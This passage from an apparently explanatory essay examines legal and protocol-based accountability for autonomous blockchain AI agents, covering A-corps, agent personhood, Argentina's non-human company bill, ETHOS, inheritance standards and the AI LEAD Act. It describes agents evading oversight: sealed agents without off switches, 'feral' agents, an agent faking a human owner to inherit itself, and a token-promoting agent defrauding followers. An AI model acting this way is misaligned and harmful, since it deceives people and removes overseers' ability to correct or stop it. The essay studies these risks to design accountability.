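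The objection holds for an agent that is already sealed and running, but liability also affects what people build. A developer who expects to pay for an agent's frauds has a reason to include an off switch or not to release it. Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of its pools four years before a court convicted one of them, so the pools' survival doesn't show what developers would do under a clear rule.

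An A-corp would also own the agent's money and computing contracts. A court could order a cloud company to end a computing contract, but it could not seize ether in a wallet whose key only the TEE holds.

### Should the agent itself be a legal person?

*Self-Sovereign Agent* considers making the agent itself a legal person for limited purposes, unlike an A-corp, which is a legal person run by AIs that are not. A court could fine the agent, order it to stop an activity, or require it to carry insurance or post a bond, but the agent would have no human-like rights. The reason is practical, since compensation has to come from something that lasts and owns assets, and it may be very hard to trace an agent's behaviour to one author once it has copied and altered itself many times.

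Operators could use this arrangement to avoid liability. The tip-posting agent's operator could withdraw the profits every week, leave $500 in the agent's wallet and tell the followers to sue the agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* therefore proposes letting authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds, and keeping people liable if they materially enabled the agent or profited from it. Human liability matters more, because some kinds of money cannot be frozen.

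In *Algorithmic Entities*, first published in 2018, the law professor Lynn LoPucki warned that companies controlled by algorithms would have their greatest advantage in crime, and that they could move to whichever jurisdiction supervised them least.

### Argentina's companies without people

Argentina may become such a jurisdiction. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to replace the company law in force since 1972. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), the bill would allow a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, with or without human shareholders. Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) reported a Senate debate in June. The bill was still in committee in late September, according to Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*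 (2026).

The bill would create two new legal forms. An automated company needs no employees for its ordinary business, and a decentralized company depends on a protocol for its governance and operation. BusinessDay notes that the company, not the AI that runs it, would be the legal person.

The Next Web reports that, under the bill, the decentralized form would still need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. It would also need a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply. An investigator could therefore start with these people. But the promoter's liability might not cover followers who lost money a year after the company was formed.

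President Javier Milei argues that companies need limited liability if their AI systems use independent judgement in unpredictable conditions, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. He also says a defined legal category would give regulators a named structure to act against. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that removing a clearly accountable human creates the kind of gap company law exists to prevent. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

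Milei's argument has merit for agents that would otherwise be unregistered. The bill would do harm if operators moved their agents into such companies to escape the personal liability they now face. Critics add that the threat of prosecution, which restrains human executives, has little effect on an algorithm.

### ETHOS

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a worldwide register called ETHOS, short for Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System. DAOs would govern it so that no single government or company could control it. Developers, regulators, auditors and users would vote on the rules, and experts' votes could count for more on their own subjects.

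Each agent would get a permanent digital identity and one of four risk classes, based on how independently it acts, how complex its decisions are, how well it adapts and how much harm it could do:

| Risk class | Examples | Treatment | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Mass surveillance, manipulative systems | Ban | Not applicable |
| High | Medical diagnosis, financial management | Strict oversight and frequent audits | Compulsory |
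| Moderate | Customer service, education | Disclosure, privacy and bias checks | Compulsory |
| Minimal | Personal assistants, recreational AI | Self-certification | Optional |

The tip-posting agent could fit three of these classes. Its operator might register it as recreation, an auditor might call it financial management, and a follower who lost money would call it manipulative. Chaffer and colleagues acknowledge that the classes may oversimplify agents with mixed risks. They would adjust an agent's class as new evidence came in through oracles, which are services that supply a blockchain with outside information.

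**Compliance tokens** would certify that an agent had met a standard, for example by passing an audit. The tokens would be "soulbound", meaning that their holders couldn't transfer them, which would prevent the trade in good reputations that ERC-8004 allows. A smart contract would flag or revoke an agent's token after a breach.

**Disputes.** Someone who lost money could file a complaint on a shared platform. Independent verifiers would examine the agent's recorded inputs and decisions, and a smart contract would carry out the result, such as a fine or compensation. But the contract could pay only from money it already controlled, and it couldn't change an agent whose harness didn't respond to it.

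**Insurance** would cost honest hobbyists less than a large deposit. Suppose 2% of insured agents each cause $12,000 of losses in a year. The insurer then needs

0.02 × $12,000 = $240

per agent, plus its own costs, and could charge less for an agent with safer controls. But liability insurance normally pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Under present law the follower often has no claim if the model devised the scheme itself, so the insurer would owe nothing either. Compulsory insurance would fill that gap only if lawmakers also created a right to compensation.

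Nobody has tested ETHOS. Chaffer and colleagues call it conceptual, suggest pilot programmes in industries such as finance, and warn that some of its parts may not work together.

### Who would make an unwilling operator join?

Car registration works partly because cars use public roads, where police can see a missing number plate, but an agent outside ETHOS or the A-corp system looks like any other account. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough and consider legal mandates. But a law that orders operators to register can't be enforced with fines against operators nobody can find, which is the accountability gap the law is meant to close.

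Rewards would attract some operators. Limited liability is valuable to a business that fears its agent's mistakes, and a certificate might win customers. Neither reward matters much to someone who operates anonymously and expects never to pay damages.

Lawmakers could instead require exchanges, stablecoin issuers and cloud companies to refuse unregistered agents. An operator might then present the agent's wallet as their own. An exchange that checks passports would still have a person's name on record, which is most of what registration is meant to achieve. But any wallet can trade on a decentralized exchange, so the operator could lie there without being identified. A strict rule would also push honest hobbyists towards services that don't check registration.

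### Agents that outlive their operators

Even a willing operator will die one day, and an agent that pays its own bills may keep running. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (August 2026) addresses this problem, along with cases where the operator loses the keys or belongs to a DAO whose members stop voting. Nothing on the blockchain marks the change. The agent, which the paper calls "feral", continues to trade, but nobody watches for errors or corrects them, and its behaviour may slowly drift from what the operator wanted.

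Its proposed remedy is a fictional Ethereum standard, ERC-42424, dated 2035. The standard would require every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. When the owner dies, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common body.

The standard relies on proof that the owner has died and that the heir is human, and the paper attacks both:

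- **False death.** Thieves bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and the protocol hands them the agent.
- **Hidden death.** Someone who holds a dead owner's keys suppresses the news and keeps the income.
- **Induced death.** Automatic inheritance of a valuable agent gives people a reason to kill its owner.
- **Self-inheritance.** The agent hires people to pass identity checks, invents a human owner and names its own wallet as the heir.

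Independent witnesses, waiting periods and a chance for the "dead" owner to object would make theft harder, but they would also bring back the courts and notaries that blockchains were meant to avoid. These attacks are thought experiments that the paper's two authors developed in dialogue with language models. They show possible weaknesses but not how likely anyone is to exploit them.

The paper rejects termination as an alternative because an agent on such infrastructure has no off switch to inherit. But an operator willing to name an heir could instead build in an expiry date. For example, the harness could stop trading unless the operator signs a message every 90 days. A long hospital stay could then end a useful agent, but no heir would have to accept an agent they don't understand, along with any lawsuits over it. An expiry date would bind only operators who choose to use one, but the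 paper acknowledges that ERC-42424 also "binds only the willing".

### Moving rules from policy into protocols

Hu and Rong conclude that rules for such agents should move from law into the technology itself. Licences, audits and fines all work by telling a person what to do, and Hu and Rong argue that decentralized AI can defeat each of the four conditions this presupposes:

- **Identifiability.** Developers can deploy a copied model under a pseudonym.
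- **Detectability.** A TEE hides whether the program complies.
- **Jurisdiction.** Activity can move abroad, as Bitcoin mining did after China's ban in 2021.
- **Responsiveness.** The developer of a sealed agent may be willing to comply but have no control over it.

Few agents make all four conditions fail. Suppose a rule requires anyone who recommends a token to disclose that they hold it. Investigators could enforce it against the tip-posting agent using only the agent's posts and the trades of a wallet they had linked to it, and a TEE hides neither. When the operator is out of reach, the conditions may still hold for a company that serves the agent, such as an exchange with a registered office and the power to close an account.

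To explain the alternative, Hu and Rong use the philosopher John Searle's distinction between two types of rule. Regulative rules govern something people could do anyway, as a speed limit governs driving. Constitutive rules define what counts as a move, as the rules of chess do. A law might forbid an agent from spending more than $100 a day, but the agent could break it. If the blockchain itself enforced the cap, a payment above it would fail, whoever had sent it. The agent could still split the payment between two wallets unless the blockchain could tell that both belonged to the same agent. Many protocol rules therefore still need some form of identification.

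One early example is ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from February 2026 for paid jobs between agents. A smart contract holds the customer's money until an evaluator confirms the work. An optional check can refuse a job if a participant's reputation is too low. If the tip-posting agent sold market reports this way, it would earn nothing from a report the evaluator rejected. The standard would not affect the agent's main scheme, because followers buy the token from strangers on an exchange.

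ERC-8004 prevents unidentified action only within its registry, although Hu and Rong claim that it makes such action impossible. An unregistered agent can't collect ratings there, but it can still post and trade. Hu and Rong also note that such standards govern only the agents that use them.

### Who may write the rules?

A protocol's designers can decide what thousands of agents may do without anyone having elected them. Hu and Rong therefore set four ethical conditions:

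- **Legitimacy.** The designers' power needs some form of public authorization. DAO votes are one model, but few people vote and the rich have more votes.
- **Contestability.** People must be able to challenge and revise a rule, for example through upgrade procedures or expiry dates.
- **Transparency.** Designers must explain the rule's values and trade-offs in ordinary language as well as publishing the code.
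- **Non-domination.** No designer, wealthy token holder or large node operator may gain arbitrary power over others.

Contestability conflicts with the permanence that makes some protocol rules hard to evade. A mistake in a rule can be corrected only if someone has the power to change the rule, and courts, lobbyists and criminals can then put pressure on that person.

People who object to a blockchain's rule can also leave by copying its open-source software, deleting the rule and starting a separate network, known as a fork. In 2016 a hacker drained an investment fund called The DAO, and most Ethereum users overrode the fund's running program by adopting a changed version of the blockchain that returned the money. They couldn't make everyone follow, and a minority carried on with the original as Ethereum Classic.

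A fork is of limited use to an agent trying to avoid a rule. It copies the ledger, but stablecoin issuers decide on which network they will redeem their tokens, and exchanges decide which tokens to list. The tip-posting agent could move to a network without the rule and find no buyers there for its token. An agent that only needs to store data or pay a friendly host would lose much less by moving.

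Hu and Rong acknowledge that authorities can still give orders to the people who build the infrastructure, such as TEE manufacturers and the maintainers of blockchain software. They consider this easier than pursuing anonymous operators because there are fewer builders. Policy would therefore continue, but with orders going to different people, and all four original conditions would have to hold for them. This supports regulating chip makers and protocol designers as well as operators, but gives little reason to expect code to replace law.

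### A US bill on developer liability

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act at the end of September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, explains that developers would be liable if their lack of reasonable care caused harm. Under the text on congress.wiki, someone who alleges a defective design would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The follower might argue that the developer should have trained the model not to promote tokens it was trading. The developer could reply that the model had no information about the trades, because the harness kept them separate from the posts.

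Victims would also have to show which model the agent was using, which is difficult if its operator switches among models from several companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. If people can download the model, damages against its developer would not remove the copies already on other people's computers.
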